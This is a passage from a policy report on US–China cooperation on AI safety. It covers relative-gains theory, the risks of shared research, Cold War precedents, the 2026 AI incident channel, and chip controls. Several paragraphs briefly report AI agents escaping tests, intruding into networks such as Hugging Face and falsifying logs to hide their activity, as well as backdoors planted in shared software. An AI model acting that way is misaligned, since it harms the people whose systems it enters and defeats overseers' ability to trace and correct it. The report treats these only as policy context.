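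Sharing is more attractive when it reduces a danger that threatens both countries equally, because the benefit raises V and W without changing the gap between them. If the testing method would also help prevent a pandemic, and that was worth another 5 to each country, V would be 7 and W would be 10. U would then be 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the United States would share the method with its rival. But if the pandemic benefit was worth only 3 to each, U would be 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, and the United States would still refuse. A shared interest in avoiding accidents always helps, but it may be too small to outweigh the partner's advantage.

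The two countries could also close the gap by trading methods. If the rival offered a different method in return, worth 5 to the United States and 2 to the rival, each country would gain 7 in total. With no gap, k would no longer matter.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted that states care about relative gains but thought Grieco was too pessimistic. Grieco wrote that a state would decline to cooperate if its partner was likely to gain more, but his formula doesn't imply this. The formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap between the two gains multiplied by k, the state's sensitivity to that gap. In Lieshout's example, one state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. The result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state cooperates although its partner gains more than twice as much.

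Lieshout also objected that Grieco had neglected what happens if the states don't cooperate. A state may accept an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself if the alternative is certain destruction. Counting the harm avoided as part of V, as in the pandemic example, partly answers this objection. It also shows why people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe will disagree about what to tell China. Nobody can measure V, W or k precisely, so the formula is more useful for identifying such disagreements than for settling them.

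### Four risks and four areas of work

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at which kinds of technical work rivals could do together. They considered four risks:

- Safety research might advance the most capable models anywhere in the world. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, but this also makes them more useful.
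- Cooperation might help a rival more than it helps the country that is ahead. The rival could learn from the results, or from the staff and resources that the project gives it access to.
- Cooperation might expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how well a model could attack a country's power grid, researchers may need detailed knowledge of the grid.
- A partner might abuse the project, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two countries write together.

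They then rated each risk for four areas of work:

| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Helping a rival more | Exposing other secrets | Allowing deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
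| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking claims, such as how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model. Checking a claim seldom teaches anyone how to build a better model, and the parties can choose in advance which facts to check. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security systems. A country that helped design a verification tool could also secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

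Methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, and researchers can't yet prove mathematically that a large language model will behave as specified. Rivals could therefore research verification together fairly safely, but they couldn't rely on the results for some time.

Protocols are written procedures and good practices. They could include a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for judging safety frameworks, and standards for protecting model weights. Writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows, so the partners need not reveal anything new. Bucknall and colleagues also class joint reviews of the science as protocols. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, had the support of 30 countries, including the United States and China.

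Protocols may carry a slightly higher risk of harmful action than their "minimal" rating implies. Governments and companies often use standards to favour their own industries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, for example, Chinese companies promoted standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and Chinese actors could then enforce those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse exceptional, and a biased standard is at least easier to notice than a backdoor.

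Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and connecting it to a country's existing systems might reveal how those systems work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that partners would be more likely to notice misuse on a shared machine, but a rival could still take what it learned there and continue the work privately on its own computers. General testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect carries much less risk, since it needn't contain dangerous questions or national secrets.

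Evaluations are difficult to share because finding out what a model can do often means improving its performance. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into the standing prompts of their reasoning models. A test for weapons-related abilities may also contain specialist knowledge about weapons, and a rival could use the score to check whether its attempts to build a dangerous model were succeeding. Tests for bias or false information pose less of a problem, as does research on why evaluations are unreliable, such as checking whether a model saw the test questions during training.

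Evaluations rank as more sensitive than verification or protocols. Governments have already done a good deal of joint testing, but those governments were mostly allies, and their network excludes China. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the American and Chinese governments discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui worked on both studies, and their advice is compatible if officials discuss their methods without sharing weapons-related questions or jailbreaks, as Canada's institute suggests.

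The ratings are the judgement of 22 people, none of whom listed a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese team might worry more about backdoors in American software. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Writing a shared glossary of AI terms carries almost no risk, but a joint test that revealed a way to cause a pandemic could be worth much more, even at moderate risk.

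### Nuclear and aviation precedents

Rival states shared some safety technology even during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, citing work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing much about American weapons. Both countries also had an interest in preventing an accidental nuclear war. In Grieco's terms, each country's own gain (V) was large, and the gap between that and its rival's gain (W) was small.

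The same kind of device was harder to share later. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but decided, partly for legal reasons, not to give it permissive action links. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Their fear closely resembles the worry about backdoors in jointly written AI software.

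In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two governments wanted to agree on ways to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The scientists could measure the size of the explosion without knowing how the weapon worked, so the governments could limit what the visitors learned. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

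The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, used similar limits. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own. These rules made surveillance tolerable for years, but the treaty's two most important members eventually left, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

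Exchange is more routine in aviation. Under international rules that grew out of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built it may take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. When a Boeing 737 operated by China Eastern crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry, and their laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders.

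Cooperating on the crash investigation was easier than sharing an AI testing method because the wreckage and recorders concerned one event, both countries' airlines flew the same type of aircraft, and the rules had set each country's role before anyone knew who might be embarrassed. Even so, China kept control of publication and had not released a final report two years after the crash.

The Soviet Union was less cooperative after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. It secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for almost a decade. It had killed 269 people, so the evidence was far more damaging to it than evidence from an ordinary accident would have been.

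An AI incident is also much easier to hide than a plane crash, as Australia's late discovery of the Medicare intrusion shows. The closest equivalent to a shared aircraft type would be an open-weight model that companies in both China and the United States use. If it failed in China, American users would want to know why, and investigators could examine the weights without asking either government for secrets.

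### Safety in parallel and common standards

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes an approach more modest than a treaty. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange selected information, both in the official dialogue they agreed to set up after the Beijing summit in May 2026 and in less sensitive meetings of outside experts.

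The United States and China could tell each other about new threats and good ways to detect dangerous abilities in AI models, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. If the details were too sensitive, they could discuss testing in more general terms. Sheehan thinks each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, but China has spent four years building a system of model registration, compulsory tests and technical standards. The United States wouldn't want to copy China's censorship, but might learn from how Chinese regulators update their rules.

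The meetings would also give the American and Chinese governments a better idea of what the other is doing. Without that information, officials in each country may assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win, which gives them a reason to hurry. Sheehan thinks detailed conversations reveal whether the other side understands a risk and has worked to prevent it, though he doesn't expect officials to believe each other's promises.

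That seems right for technical discussions, where it's hard to bluff through many follow-up questions. But these discussions are weaker evidence of what a government will do under pressure. A Chinese official, or an American one from CAISI, might explain an excellent test for hacking ability and still have no power to delay a company whose model failed it.

Supporters of common standards want countries to agree on the same steps. Strategic Foresight Group's compact would include a common protocol for managing risks, and Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues suggested talks on technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Detailed common standards would make test results easier to compare and might eventually lead countries to rely on each other's results. Safety in parallel offers neither benefit directly, although two countries that exchange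 good methods may end up with similar procedures.

Sheehan's approach, safety in parallel, is easier to start than a negotiated agreement and harder to break. Negotiators would need to agree on what a standard required and what counted as compliance, and either country might stop complying if it suspected the other of cheating. Under safety in parallel, each country takes only measures it already wants to take. Sheehan also says American officials should walk away if China offers more safety only in exchange for looser export controls, because he doubts that a government would do difficult safety work well as a reluctant concession.

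Some measures are worthwhile for one country only if the other takes them too. If American developers delayed a release for six months to fix a dangerous fault and Chinese developers carried on, the United States might lose its lead. Such a delay probably needs a binding agreement and some way to verify it. Protecting model weights from theft makes sense for American developers regardless of what Chinese developers do, so it suits safety in parallel. Sheehan accepts that his approach could prove insufficient as the technology develops, and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

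The two approaches overlap where standards merely describe good practice. Bucknall and colleagues gave protocols the lowest risk ratings of any area, so the two countries could, for example, agree on a form for reporting incidents while each decided which incidents its companies must report.

### Research contacts during the political split

American and Chinese AI policy diverged in 2025. In February, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. In September, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. But in the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance intensified over the same period.

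The oldest channel that Li describes is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and has run for twelve rounds. In August 2024, participants published a glossary that puts American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Negotiators can use it to check whether the other side means the same thing by a term, without the two countries having to adopt the same definitions.

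The International Dialogues on AI Safety, held five times since October 2023, bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and helping to develop weapons. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

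Contacts also continued through other countries and universities. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a joint list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation that convenes the scientists' dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI.

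These examples show that experts kept meeting. It is less certain that cooperation intensified, because Li lists events without counting how many took place each year. He has also held a research role at the Fudan institute that publicised the March 2026 workshop. Data on joint research papers can't settle the question either. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner in AI safety research, but they left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

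Li attributes the dialogues' survival partly to their funding. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget. Climate cooperation depended much more on senior politicians and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. The dialogues probably also survived because experts can compile glossaries and lists of dangers without revealing anything that would help a rival build a better model.

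The dialogues have had less influence on policy. According to Li, the American experts who attend are largely a separate group from the security specialists who brief Congress, and there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards work. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which may help their ideas reach officials but makes American participants wonder whether they are hearing independent opinions. Li suggests that standards bodies appoint people to follow the dialogues and that governments recruit from among the participants. The two governments' own talks may make this easier, since officials now have a use for people who know their counterparts.

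### Whether any exchange helps the side that is behind

Some opponents of cooperation would object even to these expert meetings. The country that is ahead has more to teach, so its rival could benefit more even if both sides speak equally openly. Hearing which methods failed can save a rival months of work. Safety research also has commercial and military value, because companies and armies are reluctant to use systems they can't control. If American researchers showed their Chinese colleagues how to make AI agents reliable, China might use agents sooner and more widely. CAISI estimates that leading Chinese models are six to eight months behind American ones, so saving a few months would matter.

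Sheehan replies that the balance between safety and capability matters most. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Grieco's formula can make this test more precise. Suppose a technique gives both countries a safety benefit S and also gives the rival a capability benefit C. Then V = S and W = S + C, so U = S − kC. If a percentage point of safety is worth as much as a percentage point of capability, and k is 2, then U is 25 − 2 × 2 = 21, and the United States should share the technique.

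A sceptic could accept Sheehan's percentages and still refuse to share the technique. Someone who thinks that losing the AI race would be disastrous might set k, the weight on capability gains, at 20, which gives 25 − 20 × 2 = −15. The calculation also assumes that Americans benefit from safer Chinese models as much as Chinese people do. That's plausible for an engineered pandemic but not for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Chinese hospitals. Nobody can yet measure safety well enough to say that a technique improves it by 25%, so officials would have to judge the balance case by case.

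The United States may not always be the teacher. Sheehan points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with limited computing power, and that a future advance in testing could come from China. If the American government had refused all contact, it would be less likely to hear about that advance early. Researchers also publish a great deal of safety work, which their rivals can read without attending a meeting.

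The sceptics have a better case against sharing unpublished methods for drawing out a model's abilities. If an American institute found a prompt that doubled a model's success at hacking and shared it, its Chinese counterpart could use it for attacks the next day. The institute could instead tell the Chinese testers, without sharing the prompt, that their current methods probably underestimate hacking ability. They could then measure the gap themselves.

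## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, such as an AI agent running out of control in the other country's networks. An American official who would never share testing methods with China might still want to send such a warning, and would certainly want to receive one. By late November, neither government had said publicly which incidents the channel would cover or which office would answer.

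### Three years of talks

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about the idea and approved further talks.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed, because Chinese technologists follow American work closely. Both governments published accounts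 of the meeting, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete result in the public record.

The Geneva channel disappeared after Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the people who ran it, diplomats and White House staff who lacked the technical capacity to judge frontier models and the authority to regulate them. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. A better-staffed channel might have had more defenders inside the government, but probably not enough to overcome that lack of interest.

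Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Asia Society gives the narrower wording, which leaves both countries free to use AI in systems that detect missiles or advise commanders, where a mistake could also start a war.

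The talks revived in 2026 because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government did not issue a matching statement at first. The first exchange took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced both a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

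### What the two governments have put in writing

The American and Chinese texts from September are almost identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two names probably cause little confusion, since American agencies use "super intelligence" for the same technologies as before.

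The governments differ more about where the dialogue should lead. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an important pathway for AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). They can probably set up a channel for warnings without resolving this disagreement.

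Some later claims about what the two countries agreed have much weaker support than the September texts. Several come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech he gave on 10 November. He also gave a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The main Chinese source on that meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

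| Claim | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| The governments will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Official release, 26 September |
| They will set up a channel for incidents | Same fact sheet | Same release |
| They will call the technology "super intelligence" | The White House and Trump | None |
| They expect to exchange good practice in testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | None in the September release or Xinhua's report on Shenzhen |
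| AI should stay under human control | Bessent's speech, in similar words | Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, 19 November |
| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | None |

This is shared wording, the first of the three levels of agreement, and it covers only the first two rows and perhaps the fifth. The exchange of testing practice would be a step towards shared procedure if it happened. Bessent mentioned the exchange in a prepared speech, so it is presumably American policy, but he described it as something he expected.

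Both governments had said the dialogue would hold its own session in November, but neither seems to have announced that it did. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Xinhua reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but did not mention a session. The United States had not yet published its own account of the talks when Bloomberg reported on them in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times.

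In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and the plan could include details of the channel. They are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Any progress there is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20 as a group, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Human involvement in military decisions

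Bessent counted the military understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described it in two ways in the interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any" military decisions AI makes, then that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

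Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. The first version would forbid this, while the second would allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major operation. Neither version specifies how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a list of 50 targets in ten seconds is "involved", even though they may have done little more than press a button.

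VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill, since a foreign observer can see a missile launch but not whether a human decided on it.

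Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, his defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Those plans fit the second version of the understanding fairly easily but would be hard to reconcile with the first. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is narrower than either version, but it is a firmer commitment because both governments published it.

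### From an accident to a warning

The closest model for an AI incident channel is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have both joined. It obliges a country to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any other country that an accident may affect. IAEA members adopted it five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had announced that accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected fallout.

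Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an AI channel would probably deal with incidents that seriously harm people or the economy. For example, an AI system might accidentally launch a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An American company's agent could escape from a test and do this to a hospital in Chengdu.

The American government would have to learn about an AI incident before it could tell China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal system. If an attack involving an American company's AI killed a patient in a Chinese hospital, the company might have up to 15 days to tell California, which could pass the report to Washington but wouldn't have to. The hospital might have to report the attack to Chinese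 authorities within an hour if it counts as critical infrastructure. Beijing could therefore know about the damage the same day, without knowing the cause, while Washington had heard nothing from the company that knew it.

If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, China might never send a warning, because its incident rules might not require a developer to report anything if the developer's own servers were working normally. Nuclear accidents are easier to warn about, because governments license reactors and usually hear from the operators quickly.

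The governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. This would cover an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, whereas Chan's standard of serious harm probably would not. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings but also many trivial ones, since agents may enter systems without authorisation fairly often. The governments could combine the two standards by sending a routine notice for any unauthorised entry and an urgent one when the agent is still active or has caused serious harm.

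The nuclear convention's threshold is also vague. The convention applies when a release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It has worked without a numerical threshold, so the United States and China needn't wait for a precise definition. However, a government can measure radiation and compare it with known health effects, but has no similar measure for an agent's behaviour.

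Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report its own attacks, but it might well report that criminals had obtained a dangerous model. Bessent has said that later talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

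Next, somebody has to send the message and somebody has to receive it. Triolo expects this to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. The Asia Society thinks both countries lack a suitable institution, because the people who understand frontier models have little authority and the people with authority can't evaluate the models:

- In the United States, CAISI knows most about testing models but regulates nothing. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but a spy agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent has the president's confidence and a small staff.
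- In China, the internet regulator, several economic and technology ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army all have a stake. None is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks.

So far the talks have run through the trade negotiations, with Bessent leading for the United States and China's commerce ministry announcing the first exchange. This gives the talks access to the two presidents, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by requiring each country to name a contact point available around the clock, whatever else the governments are arguing about. Sisson thinks news of the worst incidents, such as one affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, should quickly reach both leaders.

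The two countries would also have to decide what the message should contain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. The nuclear convention lists the contents in some detail, including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the amount of material released, the weather, and the protective measures the country has taken. An AI warning could be shorter, since the hospital in Chengdu would mainly need to know which systems the agent had entered, whether it was still running, how to recognise its traffic, and how to shut it out.

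Even that much could be sensitive, because to explain how the agent got in, the American government might have to describe a software flaw that also exists in American hospitals. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects such information. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither country wants those capabilities to spread. It also suggests that cyber operations are especially sensitive because of recent Chinese operations against American infrastructure. But most known incidents that would need a quick warning have been intrusions into computer systems.

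### Whether Beijing would believe the message

A researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, given current distrust, a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. The channel is meant to prevent such mistakes, but a government that attacked on purpose could also use it to claim the attack was an accident.

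An invented example shows how much false claims would weaken the channel. Suppose that out of 100 serious intrusions from American servers, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. Washington sends a message after 18 of the 20 accidents, but also falsely claims an accident after 8 of the 80 attacks. Beijing then receives 26 messages, of which 18 are true, so a message raises the probability that an intrusion was accidental from 20% to 69%. If Washington lied after half of its attacks, Beijing would receive 58 messages, and only 31% of them would be true. The channel would still give Beijing some information, but probably not enough to stop it from retaliating.

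Beijing also learns more from silence. In the first case, it hears nothing after 2 accidents and 72 attacks, so the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident falls below 3%. The more China trusted the channel, the worse an American failure to use it would look. Washington might be silent only because the company hadn't told it, which makes the domestic duty to report much more important than it first seems.

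After Chernobyl, Sweden could measure the fallout with its own instruments. China could compare an American warning with the hospital's records, which would confirm that an agent had been there but not whether anyone had sent it. The developer's records would contain more evidence, but VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The developer's records might therefore be false without the developer knowing.

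Officials will also judge messages by what the sender says elsewhere. In his interview of 20 November, Bessent said that "any" AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, though OpenAI has concluded that its own agents probably carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. If Beijing reported an accident involving a Chinese model, it would have reason to expect American officials to use the report against it in public.

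Nobody has said what should happen after a warning. The September texts do not mention helping to contain the incident, investigating it together, stopping the model or paying for the damage. Bessent has mentioned protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for later talks. In 1986 the IAEA's members adopted a convention on assistance after a nuclear accident on the same day as the one on notification. It lets a country ask others for help but doesn't oblige them to give everything it asks for. A similarly modest agreement could be useful for AI incidents. For example, a Chinese hospital could ask the American developer for a list of everything the developer's agent had changed.

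### Hotlines and unanswered calls

The September texts refer to a "communication channel", which sounds more like a military hotline than the nuclear convention. A hotline lets governments talk but usually doesn't require them to. Bessent's later phrase, a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, is closer to a notification system, but neither phrase creates a clear obligation.

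Hotlines can help prevent dangerous misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It used teleprinters so that leaders could read and think before replying. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what the Israeli government said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, in case the Soviets thought they were joining the war. An early warning about a runaway AI agent would similarly help the other government avoid mistaking the agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

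In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They reached this agreement without trusting each other's intentions, partly because its subject was so narrow.

The American experience with China is less encouraging. The two countries have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said that the couple of times the United States had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese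 balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary and said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The presidents agreed to restore military contacts when they met at Woodside, where they also discussed AI.

Chinese leaders have often withheld contact when they were angry, and an American warning about the hospital in Chengdu would come at such a moment. Low-ranking duty officers may also be reluctant to say anything before their superiors have decided on a position. Both problems are worse for a call between ministers than for a short technical notice that requires no reply. Under the nuclear convention, a country that doesn't want to speak to another can notify the IAEA instead, but no comparable agency exists for AI.

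The two militaries plan to improve their own arrangements by signing a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the September release reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The release doesn't explain how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. Both might apply if an agent from an American company entered a Chinese military network, so someone would have to decide in advance which one to use.

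### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that neither country wants to accept limits, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Events around the Shenzhen summit support him. Three days before the presidents met, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. McGuire still says the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

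Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several limited arrangements rather than one treaty.

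McGuire's limit seems right for anything that would slow a developer down, such as a common rule on when to release a model. It is less convincing for the incident channel, because most of the missing measures wouldn't require either government to trust the other. The United States could make its developers report serious incidents to a federal office, and China could extend its incident rules to harm that a Chinese model causes abroad. Each government would benefit from knowing about such incidents even if it never shared a report with the other. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would begin with this kind of work.

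Naming two offices and checking that they answer would also take little effort. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour. Even a weekly test between the American and Chinese governments would soon show whether both offices were staffed.

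## Chips, access to models and competing institutions

Washington and Beijing could exchange test messages while giving up almost nothing. Advanced chips, access to the best models and influence over global rules are worth far more, and governments have fought over all of them in recent years, often citing safety. A rough way to judge a safety claim is to ask whether the government would still want the measure if the danger disappeared.

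### American chip controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, and on 17 October 2023 it extended the restrictions to less powerful chips and more countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the restrictions aim to counter China's military modernisation. This security aim has little to do with accidents or loss of control.

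The 2023 rules covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. They did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet demand for these rentals. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented computing abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

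On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The department had earlier advised that export rules didn't cover computing capacity provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

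The limit is low. US export law measures computing power in a unit that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, and the rule allows 12 million of these units. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With 16-bit calculations, the limit equals 7.5×10^17 operations per second. A training run that achieves 40% of this performs 3×10^17 operations per second, or about 10^25 in a year. A Chinese company renting just under the limit would therefore need about a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A limit meant only to stop the most dangerous models could have been much higher, though a low one makes it harder to evade the rule by renting a little from many unrelated data centres.

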